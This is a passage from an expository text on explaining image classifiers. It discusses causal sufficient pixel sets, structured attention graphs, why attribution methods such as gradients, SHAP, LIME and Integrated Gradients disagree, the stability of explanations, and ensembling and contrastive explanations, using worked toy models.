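Kelly and Chockler's complete set for the ladybug is a compromise. Their algorithm restores pixels in order of responsibility, and at each step it tests the restored pixels alone and the rest of the photograph without them. It stops when the classifier labels the restored pixels "ladybug" and the rest something else. With the complete set hidden, ResNet50 labels what remains "leaf beetle". But these two tests can't rule out that adding a few more pixels would change the label of this larger set to "newt"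 as well.

### Neighbouring categories and weak labels

"Leaf beetle" is at least a related insect, and Kelly and Chockler found that the label for the remaining pixels is often a close relative of the original in ImageNet's category hierarchy. In their clearest example, ResNet50 labels a photograph of a monkey "colobus", but with the complete set hidden it chooses "guenon", another kind of monkey. They conclude that the network relies on the muzzle to narrow the label down to colobus.

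That is a useful kind of answer for a picture on the border between two species, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The classifier chose the label "guenon" when part of the monkey's face was blanked out, and the blank patch may have raised the guenon score as well as lowering the colobus score. It would help to know whether guenon had the second-highest score on the whole photograph. The causal definition doesn't require this check, because its output variable only records whether the label stayed the same.

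A sufficient set can also give its label with very low confidence. ResNet50 labels another photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6, but the sufficient set, which is very small, gives "washbasin" with a confidence of only 0.04. With 1,000 classes, 0.04 can be the highest confidence, but the remaining 0.96 must then be spread over at least 24 other classes. We can't tell from this how far "washbasin" was ahead of the next class.

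Kelly and Chockler therefore let the user set a minimum confidence as a fraction $\delta$ of the original. With $\delta = 0.5$, a set for the washbasin would need a confidence of at least 0.3. The complete set they show for this photograph has a confidence of 0.757, higher than that of the whole photograph. The classifier labels the remaining pixels "toilet seat".

They also looked for a set of pixels that reproduces the original confidence to four decimal places. For the washbasin, they had to restore pixels until 82% of the photograph was visible. The pixels added at this stage, which they call adjustment pixels, lowered the confidence from about 0.75 to 0.6. Yet when only those pixels are visible, the label is again "washbasin". An attribution map can't show both effects because it gives each pixel a single number.

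The label for the remaining pixels is not always so close to the original label. MobileNet, a smaller network, wrongly labelled one photograph "ox" with a confidence of 0.29. When Kelly and Chockler hid the complete set, the network labelled the rest of the photograph "moped". It labelled the adjustment pixels alone "picket fence". Kelly and Chockler suggest that the original mistake may explain this odd behaviour.

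### More than one sufficient set

A label can have several sufficient sets. Chockler and Halpern imagine a photograph of a cat in which the ears and nose, the tail and hind paws, or the front paws and fur would each be enough for "cat". They compare this with an election with three voters in which a candidate needs only one vote, so a vote from any one of them explains the victory. Under a rival definition from Mothilal and colleagues, only all three votes together would explain the victory, and only the whole list of body parts would explain "cat", which seems too demanding.

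In a photograph of a bus with a person in front of its middle, ReX's developers found that the rear tyre alone is enough for ResNet50 to label the image "bus". A set of pixels around the front tyre is also enough, but only with a very small piece of the rear tyre added.

The number of sufficient sets can be enormous. Because each one is minimal, none can contain another. Sperner's theorem, a result about collections of sets with this property, gives the largest possible number for an image of $n$ pixels:

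$$\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$$

This limit is the number of ways to choose half of the $n$ pixels, rounding down if $n$ is odd. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) show in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* that an image can reach it. Their classifier checks whether at least half of the pixels are green, and their image is entirely green, so any half of the pixels is a sufficient set. There are 6 such sets for 4 pixels and about $10^{29}$ for 100 pixels. For a 224 by 224 image, the number has about 15,000 digits.

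Most of these sets differ only trivially, since swapping one green pixel for another gives a new set. The 100-pixel image has room for only two non-overlapping sets at a time. Counting non-overlapping sets is therefore more useful, and the same three researchers did this with a tool called MultEX.

MultEX starts from ReX's responsibility map. It places a circular "searchlight" at a random position and runs the classifier with only the pixels inside the circle visible. If the classifier doesn't return the original label, MultEX enlarges the circle a few times and then moves it towards an area with higher average responsibility. If the classifier does return the label, MultEX builds a smaller set from the pixels inside the circle, adding them in order of responsibility. After many searches, it keeps the largest collection of sets whose overlap doesn't exceed a chosen limit, which was zero in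 the experiments here.

The researchers ran MultEX on about 3,900 ImageNet photographs with three networks. The table shows how many photographs had at least two non-overlapping sufficient sets, first when each set had to reach 90% of the original confidence, and then when it only had to produce the label.

| Network | At least 90% of the original confidence | Any confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1,871 of 3,923 (48%) | 3,590 of 3,923 (92%) |
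| ConvNeXt | 498 of 3,921 (13%) | 3,838 of 3,923 (98%) |
| ViT | 213 of 3,912 (5%) | 1,233 of 3,922 (31%) |

Without the threshold, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt usually have several separate sets of pixels that each produce the label. With the threshold, the result depends heavily on the network. For ConvNeXt, the share of images with more than one such set falls from 98% to 13%. The researchers take this to mean that ConvNeXt needs few pixels to produce a label but many to produce it with high confidence. These figures are minimums because the search can miss a second set.

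The most striking example is a photograph of a tennis player that ResNet50 labels "racket". MultEX found two sufficient sets that include part of the racket, each giving the label with a confidence of about 0.23. A third set lies on the player's shorts and gives the label with a confidence of 0.25. Chockler and colleagues call this a concerning finding that a tool with a single explanation could easily miss. Sun and colleagues, including Chockler and Kroening, had earlier doubted that several explanations give more insight than one, but this example is a good argument against that view.

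However, the shorts set shows only that ResNet50 outputs "racket" when nothing but the shorts is visible. The whole photograph also shows the racket, so the shorts may have made little difference there. Hiding only the shorts would test this. If the label stayed the same and the confidence barely changed, the shorts set would still be evidence that the network has learned to associate the shorts with rackets, but it would do little to explain this particular decision.

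### Structured attention graphs

*One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) made an earlier attempt to find several explanations for one image. It divided each image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and searched for minimal combinations of patches that kept at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence. There are $2^{49}$ combinations, so it used a beam search, which starts from the patches that an attribution map ranks highest, adds one patch at a time and keeps only the best few combinations at each step.

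They displayed the results as a structured attention graph, or SAG. Up to three combinations stand at the top, chosen to overlap as little as possible. Below each one, the graph shows what remains after deleting one patch, then another, along with the confidence at each step. Someone looking at the graph can see that deleting one particular patch takes the confidence from, say, 90% to 50%, while deleting another has almost no effect. (Shitole and colleagues also tested the graphs on users.)

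They found that 80% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images had a combination of ten or fewer patches, about a fifth of the picture, that kept the VGG network's confidence at 90% of the original. Their widest search found an average of 1.87 non-overlapping combinations per image, and 4.51 if two combinations could share one patch. The first average is hard to reconcile with their breakdown of the same search, which found only one combination for 79% of the images and two for 15%. Those figures would put the average nearer 1.2.

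Chockler and colleagues object that SAG checks only the confidence in the original class, not whether that class still ranks first. In their tests with ResNet50 and the 90% threshold, the original class still ranked first in 94% of SAG's results. When they lowered the threshold almost to zero, the share fell to 2%, and in one case the original class ranked 831st out of 1,000. The 2% figure is a little unfair, because Shitole and colleagues didn't intend the method to be used with a near-zero threshold.

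The objection still matters for uncertain decisions. Another class can overtake the original one only if 90% of the original confidence is less than one half, so the original confidence must be below about 56%. For an image at 95%, SAG's threshold guarantees that the label stays the same. For the ladybug, at 46%, a combination could pass with 42% confidence for ladybug and 50% for another class. The two definitions can therefore disagree only on low-confidence images, where explanations of a disputed label are most likely to be of interest.

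SAG's design also relies on the assumption, which Shitole and colleagues call reasonable, that confidence doesn't fall as more of the picture becomes visible. The washbasin is a counterexample, because ResNet50 is more confident when given only the complete set than when given the whole photograph.

### Different networks on the same picture

One network can have several sufficient sets for a picture, so different networks may well have different ones. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) used ReX to find the top-ranked set for each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with 15 networks of five types. The average size ranged from 5% of the picture for one ConvNeXt network to 25% for one Inception network. The researchers suspect that the very small sets of the ConvNeXt and EVA networks may be a sign of overfitting, where a network learns accidental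 details of its training images.

They measured overlap with the Dice coefficient:

$$D(A,B) = \frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

The overlap score is 0 when two sets have no pixels in common and 1 when they are identical. For photographs that the best network of each type had labelled correctly, the average overlap between two networks ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. These scores are low partly because the sets differ in size. A set that covers 5% of a picture and one that covers 23% can't score above about 0.36, even if the larger set contains the smaller. The sets also differ in location. On a photograph of a seashell, most of the networks' sets were near the top of the shell, while ResNet152's was in a completely different place.

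The study does not establish that the networks use different evidence, because it compared only one set of pixels per network, the one that ReX ranked highest, and most photographs probably have others. Two networks could both produce "seashell" from either part of the shell and differ only in which part ReX ranked first. Running each network on the other's set would test this.

Kelly and colleagues also found that, in all 15 networks, the average set was larger for misclassified photographs than for correctly classified ones. After allowing for differences between the networks, they put the increase at 2.6% of the picture's area, which is a small effect. "Misclassified" here means that the network disagreed with the official ImageNet label, and some of those labels are wrong or open to dispute, as Vasudevan and colleagues found with the mistakes they reviewed. The extra pixels could therefore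 come from real errors, from ambiguous pictures or from both.

Two of the photographs show how different these cases can be. One is of a grey fox that the best networks all labelled "hyena". The networks' pixel sets lay on the middle and rear of the body, and none included the tail, whose black stripe and tip help people recognise the species. This looks like a plain mistake, and the location of the sets gives some idea of how it happened.

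The other photograph is ambiguous, since its official label is "home theater" but "television" is also defensible. An EVA network labeled it "home theater", while two ConvNeXt networks labeled it "television". The sets for EVA and one of the ConvNeXt networks are very similar in size and position, so nearly the same pixels were sufficient for "home theater" in one network and "television" in the other. Both sets can be correct, because they belong to different networks. But as with Rudin's near-identical maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", the pixels alone don't show which label they explain.

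### Choices that the definition leaves open

Once we fix the classifier, the picture and the masking value, whether a set of pixels produces the label is a matter of fact. This gives the causal definition an advantage over judging explanations by eye. Sun and colleagues describe a photograph that the network Xception correctly labelled "cowboy hat", although the sufficient set they found was on the wearer's face. A test of overlap with the hat would reject that explanation, but those pixels do produce the label when the background colour hides everything else.

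The masking value can completely change which pixels are in the minimal set, much as the reference image changes the result in Integrated Gradients. Hiding a pixel that already matches the mask changes nothing, so for a duck-rabbit drawn in pure black ink on pure white paper, a white mask gives a minimal set of only ink pixels and a black mask gives one of only paper pixels. The two sets would have no pixels in common, and both would satisfy the definition.

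A classifier with only two classes must label even a blank picture "duck" or "rabbit". If it labels the blank picture "duck", then the smallest sufficient set for every duck picture is empty. Chockler and colleagues mention this possibility in their ReX paper. It should be rare with 1,000 classes, but with two classes it always happens for one of the labels.

Photographs are a less extreme case, but the masking value still matters. Shitole and colleagues found smaller sufficient combinations when they replaced hidden patches with a blurred version of the picture instead of black. They suspect that black patches create sharp edges, which lower the network's confidence. Kelly and Chockler's definitions allow all masking functions equally, including one that lays the visible pixels over another photograph. Nearly all masked pictures also look unlike anything in the training data. If 4% of a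 photograph is sufficient, we learn how the network responds to a few scattered fragments, but it may handle the whole photograph differently.

The confidence threshold is also a choice. With ResNet50, either 48% or 92% of photographs have more than one explanation, depending on the threshold. On close decisions, a threshold may have no effect. If a two-class classifier chooses a label with 52.5% confidence, a threshold of 90% of that confidence is about 47%, but any set of pixels that keeps the label already gives it more than 50%. A requirement on the gap between the two highest scores would be more useful here, for instance that the visible pixels put "duck" as far ahead of "rabbit" as the whole drawing does.

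ReX and MultEX assume that pixels are causally independent, on the grounds that covering a cat's ear doesn't change the pixels of its eye. This is true of masking. But Chockler and Halpern think there may well be causal connections between the pixels of an image, and they list this as an unsolved problem for all current methods. The two positions may concern different questions. Masking shows what the classifier would answer if part of the picture were covered, but not what it would answer if the animal itself were different, because an animal without a bill would differ in other parts of the picture as well.

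Labels for an absence are difficult for another reason. If a classifier labels a brain scan "no tumour", hardly any part of the scan stands out as the cause, because a tumour could have been anywhere. Chockler and Halpern argue that the definition still applies if we relax it, so that a set of pixels only has to produce the label with high probability over a range of possible scans. If that range covers the general population, tumours are so rare that almost any single pixel would pass as an explanation. Chockler and Halpern therefore suggest using scans of patients whose doctors already suspected a tumour. A good explanation would then cover all the likely sites, much as a radiologist might point to the most suspicious regions and say why each is harmless.

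Tools like ReX can't yet produce such an explanation, because they depend on ranking the pixels, and there is no obvious ranking for "no tumor". Chockler and Halpern propose a shortcut for cases where doctors know the minimum size of a tumor. The explanation could be a set of pixels, none of which could be part of a tumor, spaced closely enough that no tumor would fit between them.

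## Why explanation methods disagree about one decision

If we run several explanation methods on one classifier and one picture, they often mark different parts of it. The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, as a model small enough to check by hand shows. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) argue otherwise for text classifiers in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*. They argue that a trained model has only one true ranking of its inputs for a given decision, so methods that rank them differently can't all be faithful.

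### A model with two cues

Suppose a classifier detects two cues, $a$ and $b$, such as a bill and a webbed foot. Each has the value 1 when it is present and 0 when it is masked. The score for "duck" is

$$S(a,b) = 2\cdot\min(1,\;a+b)$$

and the only rival label always scores 1. With both cues present, $a+b$ is 2, so the minimum is 1, the duck score is 2 and the label is "duck". Either cue alone would also give a score of 2. With neither cue, the duck score is 0 and the rival wins.

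The gradient is zero for both cues because the score is flat when $a+b$ exceeds 1, so making the bill slightly fainter doesn't change it. Occlusion masks one part at a time and records how far the score falls. It also gives zero for both cues, because the remaining cue keeps the score at 2.

Shapley values average over the two orders in which the cues could appear. If the bill comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 2 and the foot adds nothing. If the foot comes first, the bill adds nothing. Each cue therefore gets $(2+0)/2 = 1$. Integrated Gradients also gives 1, but by another route. It fades both cues in together, so each has the value $t$ as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. The gradient for each cue is 2 until $t$ reaches one half, and 0 after that:

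$$A_a = (1-0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial a}(t,t)\,dt = \int_0^{1/2} 2\,dt + \int_{1/2}^{1} 0\,dt = 1$$

Either cue alone is a sufficient set because the label still scores 2 against the rival label's 1. The label therefore changes only when both cues are hidden, so the pair is the only necessary set.

| Question | Method | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Would a slightly fainter cue change the score? | Gradient | No (0 for each cue) |
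| Would hiding one cue change the score? | Occlusion | No (0 for each cue) |
| How much does a cue add, averaged over both orders? | Shapley values | 1 for each cue |
| How much does a cue add as both fade in together? | Integrated Gradients | 1 for each cue |
| What is enough for "duck"? | Sufficient sets | $a$ alone, or $b$ alone |
| What must we hide to lose "duck"? | Necessary set | $a$ and $b$ together |

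Every answer is correct for its own question, and we go wrong only if we use it to answer a different one, for instance by taking the zeros from occlusion to mean that the classifier does not use bills and feet.

LIME's fit can give either kind of answer, depending on how much more weight it gives masked copies that resemble the original. If all four combinations of cues have equal weight, the fit gives each cue a coefficient of 1. If the copy with both cues hidden has almost no weight, the fit gives each cue a coefficient near 0, because the other three copies all score 2.

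The masking value matters just as much. If it were 0.5 instead of 0, hiding both cues would leave $a+b$ at 1 and the duck score at 2. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients would then assign zero to both cues. The empty set would be sufficient, and no set would be necessary.

### Three sources of disagreement

The gradient and the Shapley value differ in this model because they measure different things. Neither more computing time nor a better classifier would bring them closer together.

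Methods can also disagree because their estimates contain error. Suppose SHAP sampled ten random orders for the two-cue model. The bill and the foot would get equal scores only if each came first exactly five times, which happens in about 25% of runs. In the other 75%, one cue would rank above the other, and a rerun could reverse them. A larger sample would shrink the gap but usually not remove it, so the ranking of tied parts would still be arbitrary.

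Finally, explanations may differ because the models do. If bills and webbed feet always appeared together in the training pictures, a classifier with a duck score of $2a$ would fit those pictures equally well and would also label our picture "duck" with a score of 2. For this classifier, the gradient, occlusion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all give 2 to the bill and 0 to the foot. This rightly differs from every explanation of the first classifier, because the second one doesn't use the foot.

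### A four-step check

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey methods that divide one model output among the parts of the input. They propose a check to run before treating a disagreement between such methods as a finding.

1. Make sure that both methods explain the same output and divide the picture into the same parts. In the two-cue model, each cue has a Shapley value of 1 for the duck score, but only 0.23 for the confidence in "duck", which rises from 27% without the cues to 73% with both.
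2. Compare the reference images and the way each method fills in missing parts. Some methods fill them in without regard to what is still visible, while others use values that fit the visible parts.
3. Measure the estimation error of each method by comparing it with a much longer run.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps turn up no difference that could explain it.

Sarpong and Commey think that the most commonly reported disagreements, such as those between plain gradients and SHAP, are between methods that compute different quantities, "so it would be strange if they agreed".

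The check is useful, but it can miss some differences of definition. Suppose we change the duck score to $2\cdot\min(1,\,a+3b)$. Either cue alone still gives 2, so the Shapley values are still 1 and 1. When both cues fade in together, the score now levels off at $t = 1/4$. Until then the gradients are 2 for $a$ and 6 for $b$, so Integrated Gradients gives 0.5 to $a$ and 1.5 to $b$. Both methods explain the same score with the same cues and masking value, and neither has any estimation error. They differ because Shapley values switch whole cues on and off, while Integrated Gradients follows a gradual path. Sarpong and Commey state the general principle that methods should also share a path before we compare them, but the four steps omit this.

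### Measuring disagreement

Research on this subject largely goes back to *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), in which Krishna, Han and colleagues named the problem. They interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often met conflicting explanations of the same prediction. All but one thought the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable, so the researchers based their measures of disagreement on which features each method ranks highest, in what order and with what sign.

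Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two methods have in common:

$$\text{FA} = \frac{|T_A \cap T_B|}{k}$$

$T_A$ and $T_B$ are the two sets of top features, which for pictures may be pixels or regions. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it holds the same position in both lists. Sign agreement counts it only if both methods score it as supporting the label, or both score it as counting against the label. Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign. The other two measures compare longer rankings. Rank correlation covers all the features of interest, and pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

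Studies of images often use intersection over union instead, which divides the shared area by the total area that either method marks. The two measures aren't interchangeable, because two sets of equal size that share 25% of their pixels have an intersection over union of about 0.14. Some overlap also arises by chance. Two random selections of a tenth of the picture would share a tenth of their pixels on average.

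Rank correlation can be low even when two explanation methods agree on what matters most. Jukić and colleagues give the example of the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." Two methods give nearly all the weight to "great" but put the other six words in opposite orders. The rank correlation is −0.43, although the ordinary linear correlation is 0.99. A photograph has tens of thousands of pixels, many of them in the background with importance scores near zero, so a rank correlation over all of them may mostly reflect the order of pixels that hardly matter.

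### How much methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on tables, text and images. Two of them, LIME and KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP), work by masking. The other four use gradients: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

On tables of criminal records and loan applications, the plain gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed well with Integrated Gradients. Methods from different pairs agreed much less. This fits what the methods compute, since only the second pair multiplies the gradient by the input or by its distance from a reference. The methods generally disagreed more on news texts, where rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable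 Machine Learning* (2023), which also used tables and news texts, found no pair of methods that disagreed strongly on every task and measure.

The image results come from two separate comparisons, both using ResNet-18 and ImageNet photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP scored regions taken from existing outlines of objects and agreed closely, with a feature agreement of 0.95, a rank correlation of 0.90 and a signed rank agreement of 0.82. The gradient methods scored individual pixels, and the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. Other pairs of gradient methods also disagreed strongly.

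Krishna and colleagues plausibly suggest that disagreement may depend on how finely the picture is divided, but they didn't compare any pair of methods at both levels. LIME and KernelSHAP are also similar methods, since both fit a weighted sum to masked copies and differ mainly in how much each copy counts. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad compute different quantities, so they would fail the second step of the check. The photographs were not selected for ambiguity, so we can't tell from the figures what happens when a label is in dispute.

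Two masking methods can disagree much more when they divide the picture differently. Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification*, applied LIME, SHAP and RISE to 56 mammograms that a network had classified as benign or malignant. RISE multiplies the picture by many random masks, records the network's output for each, and averages the masks, weighted by those outputs. The researchers took the pixels in LIME's six highest-ranked segments and the same number of top pixels from the SHAP and RISE maps. Any two methods shared only 20–30% of these pixels on average, and all three shared under 10%.

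LIME and SHAP used different segmentation settings in this study, whereas Krishna and colleagues gave LIME and KernelSHAP the same regions. The networks and pictures differed too, so we can't attribute the whole contrast to segmentation. The choice of measure also affected which methods seemed most similar. LIME shared the most top pixels with RISE, but the only statistically significant rank correlations were between LIME and SHAP.

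Two radiologists then scored the explanations of ten mammograms from 0 to 3 for agreement with their own opinion, and neither gave any explanation a 3. These scores measure plausibility, so they can't show which method described the network best.

The spatial pattern of a disagreement can hint at its source. Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied networks that detect malaria parasites in blood cells. For pairs of methods, they marked the pixels that both scored well above average and, separately, the pixels where the two scores differed most. Grad-CAM weights feature maps by gradients and Score-CAM weights them by the network's output, and the two differed over large connected areas. Integrated Gradients and SHAP differed in scattered specks. This study's version of SHAP averages the Integrated Gradients formula over many reference images, so the specks must come from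 the choice of references and from sampling. Because these maps show individual cells, they illustrate the pattern more than they measure it.

Kelly and Chockler compared ReX, LIME and Grad-CAM by building a sufficient set from each method's ranking of the pixels. The sets averaged 2,173 pixels with ReX, about 4% of the picture, and 7,037 with LIME, about 14%. With Grad-CAM, they averaged 2,561 pixels for ResNet50 but 30,465, about 61% of the picture, for Swin_t, a transformer network.

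A larger set contains more pixels that aren't needed to produce the label, though that doesn't make it false. ReX also has an advantage in this test because it ranks pixels by their part in small sufficient sets. The gap nearly disappears when the pixels must also reproduce the original confidence, which takes about 53% of the picture with ReX, 54% with LIME and 59% with Grad-CAM.

When methods conflict, practitioners have little basis for choosing between them. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants pairs of conflicting explanations for predictions based on a table of criminal records. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements in which it appeared and gradient times input in 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that an explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausible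 explanations over faithful ones, and when the label is disputed, two people may intuitively favour different maps.

### Reruns and retrained models

A single method can give different explanations of the same prediction. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained each prediction five times without changing the model. For each run, they drew a new set of 100 rows from the training data, and SHAP used values from those rows to represent missing features. All their data were tables, such as credit records.

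On the largest set of credit records, 42.9% of the pairs of runs gave different top-ranked features for one neural network's predictions. On two smaller datasets, the usual top feature ranked first in 96–97% of runs. The attribution values changed very little in all these cases. Small errors can change the order when several features have similar values, as with the tied cues in the two-cue model.

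Hwang and colleagues also tried summarising the training data by clusters, which made the runs much more consistent. But on the largest credit dataset, the top three features differed markedly from those obtained with all the training data in 78–90% of comparisons. The threshold for a marked difference came from a simulation that randomly shuffled a shared ranking. Using clusters changes what a missing feature means, so these explanations aren't exactly wrong, but being consistent doesn't make them correct for the original question. On images, SHAP often uses one fixed masking value, which removes this source of variation but not the variation from sampling combinations of features.

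Stability across models is harder to interpret. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes. They used two methods related to Grad-CAM to compare each network's maps from early in training with its maps after further training. LayerCAM weights each location in a feature map separately, whereas Grad-CAM++ gives each feature map a single weight. The table shows the average intersection over union between early and late maps.

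| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 has the most stable maps with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 does with Grad-CAM++. Only these top two networks change places, so this is not the complete reversal that Elangovan and Ting describe. They are still right in their main point, that anyone claiming a network has stable explanations needs to name the method.

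Low stability is not necessarily a fault here. The networks became more accurate between the two stages, so they may have started to rely on different parts of the X-rays, and a faithful map should then change. The study kept only the 2,430 of the 3,354 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. This prevents changes in accuracy from distorting the comparison, but it probably removes many of the close decisions.

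*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that models that make the same predictions can still have different attributions, and it identifies the family each model belongs to as the main cause. The two-cue model and its rival with the score $2a$ show how this can happen. This is also one possible reason why the sufficient sets that Kelly and colleagues found for 15 image networks overlapped so little.

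### Whether close decisions make it worse

Explanation methods might disagree most when the classifier is nearly undecided, but no study of image classifiers seems to have compared disagreement between methods with the gap between the two highest class scores. None of the image studies described so far compares disagreement between methods with human disagreement about the label, and it is unclear whether any other study has.

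The closest evidence comes from text, and it points the other way. Jukić and colleagues trained two kinds of network on four text datasets and sorted the texts by how often the network classified them correctly over five rounds of training. They took texts that it got right every time as easy and those it got right two or three times as ambiguous. The average correlation between methods was 0.24–0.34 on easy texts and 0.36–0.50 on ambiguous ones, and it was higher for the ambiguous texts in all four datasets. (An "ambiguous" text in their sense is one on which the network wavered during training, whatever people thought of it.)

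Their explanation is that an easy text contains many signs of the right label, so small changes barely affect the output and give gradient methods little information to use. The two-cue model behaves the same way. Suppose both cues are weak, with values of 0.3. The duck score is then 1.2, just ahead of the rival's 1, and it has not levelled off. Occlusion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all give each cue 0.6, as does the gradient multiplied by the cue's value. Only the pair is now sufficient for the label, and each cue is necessary because hiding either one removes the label.

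But the methods can disagree even when the decision is close. If both cues have their full value of 1 and the rival scores 1.9, the gap is only 0.1, yet the gradient is still 0 and the Shapley value is still 1. Agreement in this model depends on whether the cues duplicate each other, which the gap alone doesn't show.

Results on the stability of a single method tend to show the opposite. Hwang and colleagues found that repeated SHAP runs generally differed more when the predicted probability was between 0.4 and 0.6 than when it was above 0.9 or below 0.1. There were exceptions, including several models on the largest credit dataset whose explanations were less stable for confident predictions. Kanamugire and Djoumessi added noise to pictures of blood cells and found that Grad-CAM maps differed more from the originals as the network's confidence fell. The noise damaged the pictures as well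 as lowering confidence, so this doesn't show that low confidence makes maps unstable.

These findings can all be true because agreement between two methods differs from agreement between two runs of one method. To measure how much methods disagree on ambiguous images, researchers would need to compare methods that pass the first three steps of the check, and rerun each one to see how much of the disagreement is estimation error.

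### Averaging the maps or letting methods vote

If we can't tell which method to trust, we could combine them. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, combined 13 methods for networks that detect damage in grains of barley. The methods produce values on very different scales, so a simple average would mostly reflect those with the largest values. They therefore rescaled each map to a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which keeps the ranking of the pixels, then averaged the maps pixel by pixel.

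The average map did better than a randomly chosen method on many of their quality measures, and they recommend it as a fairly safe choice for people with no time to compare methods. But when some of the methods are poor, a map can beat a random choice without being good.

In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026) applied a higher standard to combined explanations by comparing them with the best single method. They used ten methods to rank square patches of ImageNet photographs and medical images, then combined the rankings by averaging or by voting rules such as the Borda count, which gives a patch more points the higher each method ranks it. To test a ranking, they masked its top 20 patches and measured how well the network still classified the images. A lower score means the ranking had found patches the network needed.

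For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, combining all the explanations worked slightly worse than using the best single method. The simple average scored 0.37 and the Borda count 0.35, against 0.34 for the best method, where lower is better. The researchers then kept only the explanations that fitted the statistical assumptions behind the voting rules, which improved the Borda count to 0.31. They call this improvement clear, but the filtered votes did worse than the best single method on another score, which was based on how masking affected the predicted label. On that score, where lower is also better, the filtered votes had 0.37 to 0.43 and the best single method had 0.34.

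The voting rules assume that each ranking is a noisy copy of one true ranking:

$$P(\pi \mid \pi^*) \propto e^{-\gamma\, d(\pi,\pi^*)}$$

$\pi^*$ is the true ranking, $\pi$ is the ranking from one method, $d$ is the distance between them, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly larger errors become less likely. This model suits repeated runs of one method, where averaging reduces the estimation error, but not methods that compute different quantities. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether a true ranking underlies the explanations.

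In the original two-cue model, the gradient and occlusion give each cue 0, while Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give each cue 1. Averaging the four results gives 0.5, which is not the correct answer to any of the questions in the table. Hiding one cue doesn't change the score, and hiding both lowers it by 2. Sufficient sets are also hard to combine. If one tool returns the bill and another returns the foot, both are right, but keeping only what both tools marked would leave nothing.

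Voting also works best when the voters make independent errors, and methods that explain the same network don't. Xu and colleagues tested independence by training networks on separate parts of the data, which made no meaningful difference to the combined explanations. But that experiment concerns errors that separate networks might share, so it can't rule out that several methods misdescribe one network in the same way.

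### What agreement is worth

Two explanation methods may agree only because they do nearly the same calculation, in which case the second adds little evidence to the first. In one of the two networks that Jukić and colleagues studied, DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP had a correlation of 1.0 on all four datasets.

Researchers can also raise agreement between explanation methods by changing the model. Jukić and colleagues added a training penalty that kept the network's internal representations of different words apart. On one dataset, this raised the average correlation between methods from 0.52 to 0.98. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between methods directly to the training objective. Such a model may be easier to explain, but its explanations don't show which method was right about the original model.

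Jukić and colleagues accept that using agreement as a test assumes most methods are close to the truth, which they can't verify, but they still think agreement adds credibility alongside other tests. That seems reasonable when the methods work in different ways and address the same question. If a gradient method and a masking method both indicate that a classifier relied on the bill, the result is less likely to come from an error peculiar to one of them. But in the two-cue model, the gradient and occlusion both give zero for each cue, even though the cues are relevant.

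Methods can even agree for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Sarpong and Commey report that guided backpropagation and deconvolution, two older gradient methods, failed a test in which maps should change substantially when random weights replace the network's learned ones. Tětková and colleagues averaged both with other methods, and Xu and colleagues included both in a vote. Elangovan and Ting say guided backpropagation acts like an edge detector. On a line drawing such as the duck-rabbit, two such methods could both trace the outline of the head regardless of what the network had learned.

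## Explaining one class rather than another

When two methods both highlight the outline of the duck-rabbit's head, both may be correct. The outline may raise the duck and rabbit scores equally. A map of either score should then highlight it, although it can't explain why the classifier chose one label over the other. We can ask three questions about a close decision: what raised the duck score, why the classifier chose duck rather than rabbit, and why the two scores were close.

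### A model with shared evidence

Suppose a drawing has three parts: an outline $s$ that fits both animals, a duck cue $d$ and a rabbit cue $r$. Each has the value 1 when visible and 0 when masked, and all three are visible. The class scores are

$$S_{\text{duck}} = 2s + d \qquad\qquad S_{\text{rabbit}} = 2s + 0.9r$$

The duck score is 3.0 and the rabbit score 2.9, so if these are the only classes, the confidence in "duck" is 52.5%. The scores are plain sums, so the gradient, occlusion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all give the same attributions.

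| Quantity explained | Outline $s$ | Duck cue $d$ | Rabbit cue $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck score | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rabbit score | 2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Duck score minus rabbit score | 0 | 1 | −0.9 |

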